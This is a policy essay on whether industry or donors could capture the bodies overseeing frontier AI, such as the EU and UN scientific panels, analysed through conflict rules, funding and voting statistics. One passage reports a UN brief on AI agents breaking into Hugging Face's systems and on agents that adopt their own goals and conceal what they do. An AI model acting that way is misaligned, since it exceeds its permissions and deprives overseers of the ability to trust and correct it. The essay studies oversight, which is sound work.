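Speed is another argument for letting the companies act. They first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September 2026 that they had decided to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together on the idea. Unnamed people provided the details of the launch and said the planners had considered several well-known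 figures for chief executive.

The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the model for the proposed body. Without similar federal oversight, the body would lack an important part of that model, and there might be nobody outside the industry who could correct a weak AI standard. The reports also don't specify what the body could do to a company that ignored its rules.

Industry can fund inspections without controlling them. The important change in Gujarat was that plants could no longer decide which auditor received the fee. The researchers had raised the central fund for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether a compulsory charge on plants would have worked as well. A charge that was fixed in advance, and that a company couldn't withdraw after a bad report, would probably give the company little influence. Voluntary contributions from three large companies would give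 each company more influence, because it could threaten to stop paying.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and use only neutral, non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This would protect the standards most strictly, since a biased standard affects every later test. But the division may be hard to maintain, because whoever builds the testing equipment also influences what evaluators can easily measure.

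Accounting offers a possible model. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recalls that the accounting profession created an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it much like a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the board that wrote the standards became separate from the industry that funded it. Its members began to work full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no power over its decisions.

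Gadinis prefers this model to a federal AI agency, whose head the president could dismiss at will. His proposal thus addresses capture by the government as well as by industry. The accounting reforms he describes changed who writes the rules, but companies generally still hire and pay the auditors who apply them. An AI standards board with the same design would need a separate way to choose and pay its inspectors.

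Even a board with a public majority, like FINRA's, may not stay independent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities, though they don't measure how often this happens. On a board with seven public members and six from industry, only one public member would have to side with industry to change the majority. That member might have been fully independent when appointed and later started consulting for a company. The board would still satisfy a rule that counts seats by label.

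On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant companies' influence over them, and disputes who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. This is Stigler's concern about regulation that keeps out competitors, since a costly test is a heavier burden for a small developer than for Google.

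Cohere would also gain commercially from lighter rules or a seat on the board. And large companies may support expensive tests because the tests are needed. A charge that rose with a company's revenue would reduce the burden on smaller developers without weakening the tests. But it would leave open Gomez's question about who takes part, because three companies would still have chosen the first board.

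## Who sits on the bodies that oversee frontier AI

Studies of industry influence on AI policy have mostly relied on what experts believe or what journalists report. In the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named advocacy (13 interviews) and information management (nine) almost as often as agenda-setting and academic capture. These counts show which channels experts consider important, but not how often a channel changed a decision. An expert could reasonably name academic capture as a channel because a company funded a professor who advised a ministry, even if the ministry rejected the advice.

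Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026), a team led from Trinity College Dublin, checked 100 news articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 against a list of 27 mechanisms of corporate capture. They found 249 cases. Press reports can show that a meeting or a lobbying campaign took place. But journalists write more about conflict than about routine work, they rarely see private conversations, and a failed attempt at influence can get as much coverage as a successful one. A count of cases therefore can't show how much policy would have differed without them.

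Membership records give firmer evidence, but only about who holds a seat and sometimes who pays that person. A tie in these records is not evidence of misconduct. Two public panels appointed in 2026 have published their members' names, one with 60 members in the European Union and one with 40 at the United Nations.

### How the European Union chose its panel

*Article 68* of the EU's AI Act requires a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel warns the office of systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models), helps it develop tests and advises it on how to classify models. The office needs this help because its own evaluation unit is small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit had 36 staff just before the Commission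 gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026.

The European Commission recruited the panel through an open call. Its notice, *Commission seeks experts*, required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience and to apply by 14 September 2025. The Commission announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI. The Commission chooses members from whoever applies, so self-selection can shape the panel. There is little room for co-optation, because members don't choose their successors and only recommend a chair and vice-chair. Terms last two years, and the regulation doesn't limit how often the Commission may renew them. A member who wants another term has a reason to please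 the Commission, which would matter if government rather than industry captured the panel.

The regulation also sets quotas by nationality. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members, as long as it has qualified applicants. Citizens of these 30 countries must fill at least four fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60. The European Commission publishes every member's nationality, which makes the result easy to check:

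| Nationality | Members |
|---|---|
| Seven countries with three members each (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden) | 21 |
| Six countries with two members each | 12 |
| Sixteen countries with one member each | 16 |
| Outside the 30 countries | 11 |

Only Liechtenstein has no member. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to outsiders, including two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians. Because the leading frontier companies are mostly American, the limit on outsiders probably excluded some specialists who know those companies well and some who have ties to them.

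Nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. Three current members of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two former ones are on the panel, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. All five have different nationalities (Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish), so they look as diverse as possible under the quota. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* lists three more members who share an affiliation, and they are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese.

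Colleagues often disagree, and a centre that specialises in evaluating AI will naturally produce several good candidates. But a nationality quota won't reveal whether people who have worked together share assumptions about which dangers matter. A panel that wanted varied opinions would also need to consider where its members trained and worked.

### What the EU's conflict rules cover

Members of the European Commission's scientific panel may not be employees of an AI provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". They must also declare other interests. The declaration form in the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) covers much more than the ban does.

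| Tie | Does the ban name it? | What members must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Job with a provider | Yes, during the term | Jobs in the past five years |
| Own contract with a provider | Yes, during the term | Consulting and advisory work in the past five years |
| Shares | No | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes |
| Company support for the member's research institution | No | Support in the past five years, including help other than money |
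| Foundation grant | No | Support in the past five years, if the foundation has an interest in the field |
| Job with a provider after the term | No | Upcoming activities that change the declaration |

The wording of the ban thus doesn't cover shares or an employer's contracts, but the AI Act still requires members to be independent of every provider. The Commission may reject an applicant over any interest that it thinks could compromise their advice, or appoint them but keep them out of certain meetings, drafts or votes. A "yes" on the form does not automatically disqualify anyone. Officials judge each case individually, and the regulation does not require them to publish their reasons.

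Several kinds of ties are hard to classify. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into use under their own name, even free of charge. A university that releases a free translation tool might meet that definition, so its professors would be employees of a provider. Most of the panel's members work in academia, so the Commission is unlikely to have read the ban that strictly. The phrase about affecting independence presumably lets it ignore such cases, but it also lets officials excuse more serious ties.

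The €10,000 threshold applies to each company separately, so someone who holds €9,000 of shares in each of five AI companies has €45,000 invested in the industry and nothing to declare under the form's financial heading. The form would therefore be more likely to identify an exclusive tie than a broad one, which is a reasonable priority given what the FDA studies found about exclusive ties.

A company's ties to a member's employer are the most difficult case. The form covers research support that a company gives to a member's institution, but a fee for testing a model may not count as research support. A careful applicant could declare the fee under "other relevant information", while another might leave it out. Free access to a model seems easier to classify, because the form mentions non-monetary support. One panel member, Hjalmar Wijk, has worked at METR, and OpenAI gave METR free model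 access for the Hugging Face investigation. A METR employee on the panel would apparently have to declare that access, but it would not bar them from serving.

People disagreed about these rules before the Commission appointed anyone. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts of interest. It also warns that companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel is not objectively impartial. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asks the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

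*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that the panel could include experts with industry ties if enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial. It says the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work, and warns against a panel of retirees who have lost touch with frontier models.

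If each member must be free of conflicts, the Commission should reject anyone with a tie. If only the group must be impartial, the Commission can accept some members with ties, but it must decide how many and keep them from writing opinions on their own funders. The regulation follows the first approach for jobs and contracts and, more or less, the second for everything else.

### Counting the EU members' ties

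The Commission's membership page lists members' names and nationalities. According to the page, most members work in academia and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Biographies and declarations are in a separate document, which is needed to count how many members used to work for frontier companies, own shares in them or have employers that receive money from them.

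Announcements by institutes, press reports and UN biographies identify the workplaces of ten members. Eight are at universities or research institutes. Mantas Mazeika works at an American non-profit, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*. The tenth, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has posts at a university and a non-profit. None of the ten works for a frontier company, as expected under the ban. They are not a random sample of the 60, because only some institutions advertise appointments.

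At least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, formerly worked at OpenAI. This doesn't show that either favours the company, since people leave employers for many reasons, including disagreement. They also have experience that a small evaluation unit lacks. But a study that used only members' current employers would code both as having no tie to industry.

The rules require the declarations to be published, which is much better than the practice of many expert bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, proposed in its *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* that the Commission publish them within two weeks, but the final text only requires publication "without undue delay". The Commission takes technical measures to keep the forms out of search engines and retains applicants' personal data only for the panel's term of office. Anyone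 who wants to compare members' ties with their later careers will have to save the forms before that term ends.

### Who can make the EU panel act

The panel's composition affects each of its powers differently because they require different levels of support. A qualified alert, which is a formal warning to the AI Office, needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 with 60 seats filled. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the matter. A request for a company's internal documents needs the support of a third of the members, or 20, and the office may still refuse it.

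An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Thirty members could stop an alert by not responding. A group that wanted to block an alert would therefore need one person fewer than a group that wanted to issue one, and its members would not have to defend their position. This makes it somewhat easier for a company that wants to prevent alerts to capture the panel than for a funder that wants them issued.

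Recusals could make the difference larger. If ten members must withdraw from a vote because of ties to the company concerned, and the threshold stays at 31, an alert needs the support of 62% of the remaining 50. If each voting member has a 60% chance of supporting the alert, independently of the others, the alert's chance of passing falls from more than 90% to about 45%. A rule meant to limit the company's influence would then help the company avoid an alert. The panel could ease the problem in its rules of procedure, for example by treating silence as consent.

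A small team does most of the detailed work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Only these three can see documents that the Commission obtains from a company on their behalf, so the other 57 members may have to vote on an alert without having seen the evidence. These three members' ties matter much more than those of the average panel member, because one vote is decisive far more often in a group of three than in a large committee. Although the Commission must consider conflicts of interest, it chooses the team itself.

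Payment rules also slightly encourage self-selection. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation does not promise a fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. In the model of costly meetings, the people who attend are those with strong opinions. Unpaid alerts would similarly attract members who feel strongly about a danger, or whose employers give them time for the work.

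The panel is too new for anyone to judge its decisions. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* dates the second regular meeting to 23 November. Carpenter and Moss define capture as requiring a consistent or repeated shift, which two or three meetings can't show.

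### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel covers only non-military uses and does not make rules. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

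The UN gave seats to about 1.5% of applicants, so it had far more choice than a regulator that needs a few specialists in testing. But the Secretary-General sent the General Assembly 40 names for 40 seats, so most of the selection took place before governments voted. Outsiders can't tell whether company employees applied more often than academics or were more likely to be chosen when they did, without figures on all applicants.

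When Secretary-General António Guterres presented the candidates for the United Nations panel, he said that all members would serve as private individuals, independent of any government, company or institution, according to *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, from the Slovak news agency SITA. Several nonetheless work for companies that develop AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each member, and the number with company ties depends on how one counts them.

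| Counting rule | Members | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Works for Google DeepMind or Meta, which build frontier models | 2 | 5% |
| Also counting Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank | 5 | 12.5% |
| Also counting founders, partners and heads of smaller technology firms | 10 | 25% |
| Also counting the founder of Alibaba Cloud and the head of a publicly backed language model | 12 | 30% |

The five clear cases are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank. Microsoft could belong in the first row, since it is a major investor in OpenAI and builds its own models. The smaller firms vary widely. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist, whereas Awa Bousso Dramé heads CoastGIS, which has no obvious stake in how governments treat frontier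 models.

The last two cases are harder to classify. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but has directed a Chinese laboratory since 2023, and his biography doesn't show whether he kept any shares. Leslie Teo has no employer in the industry, but he leads a large language model project at AI Singapore, so he develops the kind of model the panel assesses. Two other biographies name no current employer, and none of the biographies covers research funding or investments, so the share of members with any tie to the industry could be higher than even the 30%.

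None of the five company employees on the UN panel could serve on the EU panel while keeping their jobs. The stricter EU rule suits a panel whose advice can lead to an investigation of a named company. The UN panel summarises research for governments, and company employees can correct outdated claims. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had earlier recommended an advisory council for industry and no more than three experts with industry ties in any working group. Under that plan, companies would have supplied information mostly from outside the panel.

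Five of the panel's 40 members can't outvote the rest, but the panel may not decide much by voting. If it writes by consensus, one persistent member can weaken a sentence that the other 39 would have accepted. Its preliminary report presented a broad consensus and noted that no member endorsed every point. The report leaves out the disagreements, so readers can't tell whether company employees, or anyone else, used such influence.

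### What the UN discloses

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised that report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that it names the panel's donors but gives no amounts, no conditions and no division between cash and other support. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report also contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues add that this "is not evidence of capture".

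Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the public cannot see the disclosures. Other scientific bodies vary in how open they are, according to Tucker and colleagues. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Confidential review can work if outsiders trust the reviewers, and it may persuade people with complicated finances to serve. It is less convincing when the reviewers work for the organisation that chose the members.

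Some of the gaps go back to the panel's creation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would make its rules of procedure. For the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states sets such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. But governments also approve the climate panel's summary line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider its sharpest problem of independence.

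The UN's AI panel seems better protected on that point. The UN says the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Tucker and colleagues still want a clearer separation, because the secretariat is run from a UN office with its own policy goals. They also propose pooled funding, a published method for ranking topics, a conflict-of-interest committee and rules on recusal. They disclose that co-author Virginia Dignum belonged to the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their laboratory receives money from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation.

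One criticism of the preliminary report is that it relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, including benchmark scores, even though it warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems. A panel with no ties to any company would have the same difficulty, because companies control access to unreleased models. Industry can therefore influence a panel's conclusions by supplying most of the data.

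In September 2026, Ahmed reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" (Ahmed 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). Acknowledging a conflict can mean admitting a failure, or it can mean that a member disclosed an interest and the UN had already dealt with it. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, gives some support to the second reading, writing that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Without access to the declarations, outsiders can't check which reading fits a particular member.

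The panel had criticised OpenAI four days before the newspaper's report, in its first thematic brief, which examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to the United Nations' summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A panel that OpenAI controlled would have been unlikely to publish this. But the brief is weak evidence against influence by other interests, because a donor who considers AI dangerous would have welcomed it, and so would a neutral reader who thought it correct.

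### One scientist with several seats

Only one person, Yoshua Bengio, sits on both the EU and the UN panel. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and co-chairs the UN panel. An overlap of one is about what chance would produce. If both panels had drawn their members at random from the same 2,600 people, they would have shared about 0.9 members on average (60 × 40 / 2,600).

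Institutional overlap is more common. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its members on the EU panel, and an earlier ELLIS announcement (2026) names four others on the UN panel. However, belonging to the same large network is a much looser tie than sharing an employer.

Bengio's case raises a different issue because his roles, which Kahl's article lists, give him several kinds of authority. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and had authority over its scope and choice of writers. He joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. He also chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute.

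Two of these roles involve public money for organisations that he founded. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the AI institute he founded in Quebec. The government cited the institute's unique relationship with him as chair of the report. The Alignment Project also gave LawZero, his non-profit, a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that he leads. The grant goes to LawZero, not to him personally, and the government announced the project.

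The government has answered some of the questions about these arrangements. In the House of Lords, a minister confirmed that officials had assessed conflicts of interest before the Mila contract, but did not agree to publish the assessment, saying the law required only confirmation that it existed. In October 2026 the government said the Alignment Project's advisory board had no role in choosing grants. It did not say, though asked, what interests board members had declared or whether any had withdrawn.

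Keeping advisers out of grant decisions prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but it does less to prevent conflicts earlier, when someone decides what the fund is for. If an adviser suggests that a fund should support research on a certain kind of AI system, and the adviser's group is one of the few working on it, that group has a better chance of getting a grant even though other people judge the applications. The fund published its first call on the day it announced the board, so the board could have shaped the call only if officials had consulted it beforehand. Kahl says it is not known whether they did, and he directs his questions to the institutions and does not present them as allegations against Bengio.

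There are good reasons to give a leading scientist several roles. He knows the research, other scientists will answer his calls, and his views on AI risk are well known, so officials can allow for them, as the ministry does in Crawford and Sobel's model when it knows the expert's bias. The Mila contract also had a practical purpose, since the report needed writers who answered to its chair. A less distinguished chair with no connection to any research institute would have made the arrangements tidier but might have produced a worse report.

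The main drawback of shared membership may be a loss of independent judgement. Suppose three bodies each have a 70% chance of judging a danger correctly. If they judge independently, at least two of them will be right about 78% of the time. If all three follow the same expert, they will be right 70% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation even though it reflects only that expert's opinion. Actual bodies are far from this extreme, since Bengio is one of 60 members on one panel and one of 40 on another. The problem would grow if several bodies also started from the same report.

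One appointment can also help lead to another. When the British government named Bengio as chair, it mentioned his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. Kahl compares this to what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which recognition attracts further recognition. The pattern resembles co-optation across several institutions, though nobody has to intend it. Kahl concedes that multiple appointments may equally reflect independent judgements that the same person is the best candidate.

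### Funders concerned about AI risk

Some critics suspect capture by donors and foundations that see advanced AI as a possible catastrophe and fund research on it. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* raises this possibility for the EU. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters prioritize dangers that could kill a large share of humanity.

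Suspicion of foundation funding deserves the same treatment as suspicion of industry funding, because both can influence experts in the same way. A researcher who depends on a foundation for next year's salary has a reason to study what the foundation cares about and to avoid concluding that the danger from AI is small. If a few donors support most of a field, people who disagree with them may leave it or never enter. An official who later looks for experts will find that most of them share the donors' concerns, even if no donor has spoken to the official.

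Donors may also have investments in the companies under review. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led an early investment round in Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Both he and the institute were among LawZero's first donors. An expert supported by such a donor has indirect links to a frontier company and to a campaign for stricter rules, and these links could influence the expert in opposite directions. A study that coded each expert as tied either to industry or to safety groups would have no category for such an expert.

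Foundation money differs from company money because a company gains directly when a panel approves its model, while most foundations gain only the satisfaction of seeing their views prevail. Foundations may be right about the danger, but a sincere belief can still be narrow, and Carpenter and Moss allow that activists can capture a regulator. A foundation's success counts as capture if it moved a body's decisions away from the public interest, but people disagree about what the public interest in AI is.

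It is hard to tell from the text of the UN panel's preliminary report whether its members' own views shaped it. Tucker and colleagues find that the report gives much more attention to frontier models and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they ask the panel to explain how it ranked its topics. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* goes further, arguing that the report's definition of AI reflects Bengio's outlook and that warnings about human extinction act as free advertising for AI companies.

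Another critic reads the same report as too friendly to private investment. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It*, a country can build its own data centres with domestic firms and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. Critics have thus linked one report to both the agenda of people who fear AI and the interests of people who sell it. This shows how easily a reader can attribute almost any conclusion to capture by some group, though it doesn't prove that the report is balanced, because a text can be wrong in several directions. The argument about free advertising is especially hard to test because it treats even a warning about the companies as a service to them.

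The Commission's call for applicants is a simpler explanation for any lean toward extreme risks on the EU panel. The call listed eight areas of expertise. Cyberattacks, the theft or escape of models, and emergent risks such as deceptive behaviour by models each had their own area, while discrimination and fundamental rights appeared only as items within broader areas. People who study catastrophic risk could easily see their field in this list, and would probably have applied in large numbers whoever paid their salaries. The lean would be capture only if an interested party had arranged the wording of the call or the law behind it. If officials chose the wording because the AI Act gives them duties on systemic risk, the remedy would be to change the call or the law.

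Excluding everyone with foundation money could also push researchers toward industry, since those who give up a foundation grant may have to replace it with a company's. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding to reduce industry's influence, and philanthropy is one of the few sources large enough to provide it. Public money avoids ties to foundations and companies but creates one to the government, as the dispute over EPA grant holders showed. A panel that drew on all three sources would at least have members whose funders want different things. The Commission could check for this mix using the declarations it already collects, which cover support from companies, governments and non-profits.

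## Signals that would reveal capture, and how to measure them

A membership record can establish who sits on a body, but proof of capture takes much more. Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims that an industry has captured a regulator:

1. A definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
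3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They call this the gold standard, and very few cases come near it. Their closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-abolished agency that decided which airlines could enter the market, and even there they found the third element hard to establish. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so difficult to identify.

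A body's composition meets none of the three requirements. Suppose seven of a board's nine members used to work for frontier companies. That number doesn't define the public interest. It also doesn't show that the board's decisions shifted, since the same seven people might have made the tests stricter. Nor does it show what the companies did, because the seven may have been the best qualified applicants. An investigator can use composition to decide where to look, but a claim of capture needs evidence about decisions and about the companies' part in them.

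For the first requirement, Carpenter suggests in an article on ProMarket that researchers could take their definition of the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. The EU's AI Act is a similar text. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the EU panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or if the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Anyone who knows how a company trained its model can check the second ground, but honest experts may disagree about the first. The panel may issue alerts but has no duty to, so its silence about a large model would not breach the law.

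Researchers skip the third requirement most often. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which gained from having fewer competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, report that a closer study found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good. They also describe the Minerals Management Service, which many people regard as a typical captured regulator. Some of the pressure on it to favour industry came from voters and elected legislators.

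Capture is also harder to identify when the subject is complex. Moss and Carpenter cite a model by Nolan McCarty in which regulators who need specialised information from companies make decisions that seem to favour industry, even though they are pursuing the public interest. Frontier AI fits this description well, so a lenient AI body could be doing the best it can with what the companies tell it.

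### Measures of composition

Four measures describe who sits on a body. In the table, *n* and *m* are the numbers of seats on two bodies, and *N* is the number of people in the pool that both draw from.

| Signal | Formula | Data | Benchmark | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of tied members | Tied share of members − tied share of pool | Declarations; list of qualified people | Random draws from the pool | Tied candidates had rarer skills |
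| Concentration of funding | Sum of the squares of each funder's share | Amount from each funder | The same sum for the pool | Few organisations fund the field |
| Overlap with another body | Shared members − (*n* × *m* / *N*) | Both membership lists | Zero | The same people are best qualified for both |
| Nomination by members | New members whom existing members proposed ÷ all new members | Source of each nomination | Similar bodies with open recruitment | Members know the field best |

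The list of qualified people is the hardest of these data to obtain, because an expert body isn't drawn from a known membership the way a legislative committee is. The European Commission's reserve list for its scientific panel is a partial substitute, since it contains people who met the criteria but did not get a seat. Suppose 24 of the panel's 60 members have ties to a frontier company, as do 42 of 140 people on the reserve list. People with ties would then make up 40% of the panel and 33% of the combined group of 200. Choosing 60 of the 200 at random would seat at least 24 people with ties about 11% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the Commission preferred them. If 30 of the 66 people with ties had seats, the evidence would be much stronger, because random selection would seat that many less than 0.1% of the time. But this comparison would miss any skew in who chose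 to apply, and the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the reserve list.

The funding measure, which economists call the Herfindahl index, is easier to interpret if you take its reciprocal, which gives the equivalent number of equal funders. If four funders each supply a quarter of the members' outside money, the squared shares sum to 0.25, and the reciprocal is four. If one supplies 70% and three supply 10% each, the sum is 0.52, equivalent to about two equal funders. In the second case, a single foundation or company could affect much of the panel by changing its priorities.

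This calculation requires the amount of each member's funding, which the European Commission's form doesn't ask for. Members name each source of research support and give its dates, but they don't have to say how much they received, so a €500 travel grant can look the same as a €5 million laboratory. The EU's food safety authority collects more detail, and a declaration it published (EFSA, 2026) gives the percentage effect of an interest on the expert's annual earnings. Without such figures, an analyst can only count how many members each funder supports.

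Analysts can also measure overlap within a body as the share of member pairs with a common affiliation. The EU panel's 60 members form 1,770 pairs. The three from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems account for three of these pairs, and the five present and former members of one Cambridge centre account for ten, so at least 0.7% of pairs share an affiliation. Nobody can say whether this is high without the same figure for the pool.

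The share of members nominated by other members is zero for ordinary seats on the EU panel, but the European Commission reports that members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. A count of formal nominations would miss a member who quietly recommends a colleague to an official.

### What votes can prove

The simplest measure of conduct is how much more often members with ties to the company vote in its favor than members without ties do. If both groups have seen the same evidence, the benchmark is a difference of zero. A difference may be innocent, since the members with ties may understand the evidence better.

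Suppose the members of a small panel vote on whether various models are safe enough. Tied members favour the company in 42 of 60 votes (70%) and untied members in 33 of 60 (55%), a gap of 15 percentage points. Overall, 62.5% of votes favour the company. Dividing the gap by the error expected from chance gives:

*z* = (0.70 − 0.55) / √(0.625 × 0.375 × (1/60 + 1/60)) = 0.15 / 0.088 ≈ 1.7

If ties made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold, which requires a *z* of at least 1.96. But it doesn't show that the panel is unbiased either. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +32 points, so the true bias could be zero or twice the observed gap.

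How many votes would settle the matter? For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 160 votes

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 60 votes per group, the chance of detection is only about 40%. A panel with five tied and five untied members would collect 60 votes per group in 12 cases, but would need 32 cases to collect the 160 required for an 80% chance. At six cases a year, that would take more than five years.

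In practice it would often need longer, because the formula treats every vote as independent. Votes on the same case tend to agree, since members are judging the same model. If tied and untied members sit on different cases, one group may happen to get safer models. With five votes per case and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, to about 350 per group.

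The problem disappears when both groups vote on every case and the analyst compares them case by case, and fewer votes may then be enough. But each member also votes many times, and some members are more lenient than others for reasons unrelated to ties. If the correlation among one member's votes is 0.05, five tied members can never supply the equivalent of more than 100 independent votes (5/0.05), however many cases they decide. An analyst can avoid this limit when a member has a tie to only one company, by comparing the member's votes on that company's cases with their votes on other companies' cases, much as the patent-examiner study compared each examiner's decisions across firms.

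A small AI panel could thus be biased for years without its votes proving it. Larger bodies collect votes faster, since one decision by the full EU panel could produce 60. But 60 votes on one alert concern one model and one company, and something unusual about that case could explain the whole gap.

### Blind repeat evaluation

A second evaluation of the same model can show much sooner whether an oversight body has been captured. A team that doesn't know the first result repeats the body's tests on the same version of the model. The signal is the share of tests in which the body found the model safe minus the share in which the second team did. Repeat measurements exposed false pollution reports in Gujarat this way. Because both teams judge the same items, differences between models can't explain the gap, and a single evaluation can supply dozens of comparisons.

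Suppose a body checks 40 safeguards on one model, and a second team then checks the same 40.

| | Second team: adequate | Second team: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Body: adequate | 25 | 9 |
| Body: inadequate | 1 | 5 |

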